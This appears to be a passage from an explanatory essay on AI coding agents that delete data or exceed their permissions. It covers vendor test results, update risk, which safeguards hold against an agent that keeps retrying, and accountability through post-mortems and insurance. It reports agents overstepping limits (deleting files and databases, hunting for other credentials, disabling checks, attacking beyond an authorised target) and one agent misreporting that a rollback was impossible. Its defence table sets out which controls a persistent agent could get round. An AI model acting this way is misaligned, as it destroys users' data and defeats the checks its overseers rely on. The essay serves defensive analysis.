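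The agent's main advantage is that a company can test it far more thoroughly than it could test a person. The company can present an agent with the same tempting but dangerous command 10,000 times in an isolated copy of the system, which would be impossible with a junior developer. If the runs are independent and the agent deletes nothing, its true deletion rate in that situation is probably below 0.03%.

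The model's developer can then correct the fault in every copy by releasing a new version that replaces the old one wherever customers use it, whereas retraining one employee does not improve the next. After OpenAI's training with simulated edits, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, according to OwnYourAI, which reproduces the company's figures. Its predecessor scored 0.76, and GPT-5-Codex, three versions before that, scored 0.66. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that failures fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or get around controls.

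These are the developers' own figures, and they depend on how the developer sets up the test. In another of Anthropic's tests, which started the model partway through a session, Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. A test can also easily make an agent seem safer than it is. In Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios, a passage stating the permitted scope was enough to make one agent look perfect. Anthropic wrote that the later Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

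A fault introduced by a model update also affects every copy that receives it. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several respects, including resistance to prompt injection, although additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. Junior developers have different weaknesses and usually have bad days at different times, but copies of a model share the same weaknesses and may all get worse on the day of an update. This makes them a single failure domain. A company can reduce the risk by trying a new version on a few unimportant tasks before giving it to every team.

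### Defences against accident and defences against intent

Most of the safeguards in the earlier cases rely on the operator not working against them. A person who mistypes a server's name is relieved when a control blocks the command, and tries to correct the error. An agent may treat the same block as an obstacle to finishing its task.

Suppose an operator could delete a database in ten ways and the company has blocked nine of them. The blocks stop 90% of slips that land on one of the ten at random. But they only delay an operator that tries another way after each failure, which always gets through, after an average of five and a half attempts.

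Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, mistake a shared resource for a temporary one, or follow instructions planted by an attacker. The model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

Only the honest mistake closely resembles the slips and mistakes that engineers designed these defences to handle. The overeager agent has no hostile aim, but it may search for another access token or switch off a check, as an intruder would. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked a real company. OpenAI later built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and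 GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

That improvement is encouraging, but a company can't set permissions assuming it will hold for every task and every later model. The company needs to know which defences would still work if the agent tried to get around them.

| Defence | Against a slip | Against an operator that keeps trying |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the operator can supply itself | Stops some slips | Fails |
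| Delay before permanent deletion | Leaves time to cancel | Fails if the same credential can shorten the delay |
| Rate limit | Keeps the loss small until somebody notices | Fails if another tool has no limit |
| Least privilege | Blocks commands outside the task | Works if no stronger credential is within reach |
| Independent backup | Restores the data | Works if the operator cannot reach the backup's credential |

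The defences that still work for an AI agent are the ones that computer security already used against intruders. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly to limit the damage from accidents, but it also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen credential. The useful test for an agent is to ask what an intruder could destroy after taking over the computer where it runs.

Companies can also limit an agent's persistence directly. When Claude Code blocks an action in auto mode, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. The agent may not follow that instruction, but Claude Code also enforces a limit by stopping and turning to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A junior developer's manager would probably also want to know after the third refusal.

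### What "blameless" could mean for an agent

Denmark gave air traffic controllers immunity because they had something to lose by reporting their mistakes. An agent has nothing to lose, so promising not to punish it gives no reason to expect more accurate accounts. Baude's agent told him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", and its account of the loss happened to be right, but Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. Reviewers therefore need complete logs that the agent cannot alter.

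An ordinary blameless post-mortem still makes sense for the engineer who was using the agent, because that engineer is in much the same position as any other operator. Engineers who expect punishment may hide that they switched off the prompts or let the agent work alone overnight, and a reviewer needs to know those details.

Deciding what to offer the companies that build or deploy agents is harder. They hold most of the useful evidence, including logs, settings and near misses that never reach the press, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private. Anthropic chose to publish examples from its internal log, but AWS did not publish its review of the Kiro outage. Outsiders such as Cyera have to count public reports. Some protection for companies that share their incidents might produce much better data, as it did in Danish aviation.

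The argument for sparing an operator punishment is that a slip involves no choice. But a developer that releases an agent with weak defaults, or an employer that gives it an administrator's credential, usually had time to consider the risk. If immunity also protected them from paying for the damage, they would have less reason to prevent it. A compromise based on NASA's reporting system would stop anyone from using a company's report against it but let customers and regulators act on evidence from elsewhere. Gross negligence would have to remain unprotected, as it is in Denmark.

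Insurance could compensate the customer without having to find anyone at fault. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that providers make promises that others can check against records, including a promise about destructive actions taken without consent. That promise would have covered the Replit deletion if the provider had declared the database tool destructive and recorded that the tool ran without authorisation.

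The paper also describes a case that would be harder to cover, in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol misread the location of a folder and deleted a user's entire home directory. The scheme could require approval for the exact command, but it could not determine which files the command would delete or whether the user had agreed to lose each of them. A user who approved the command without understanding it would have formally consented and might have no claim.
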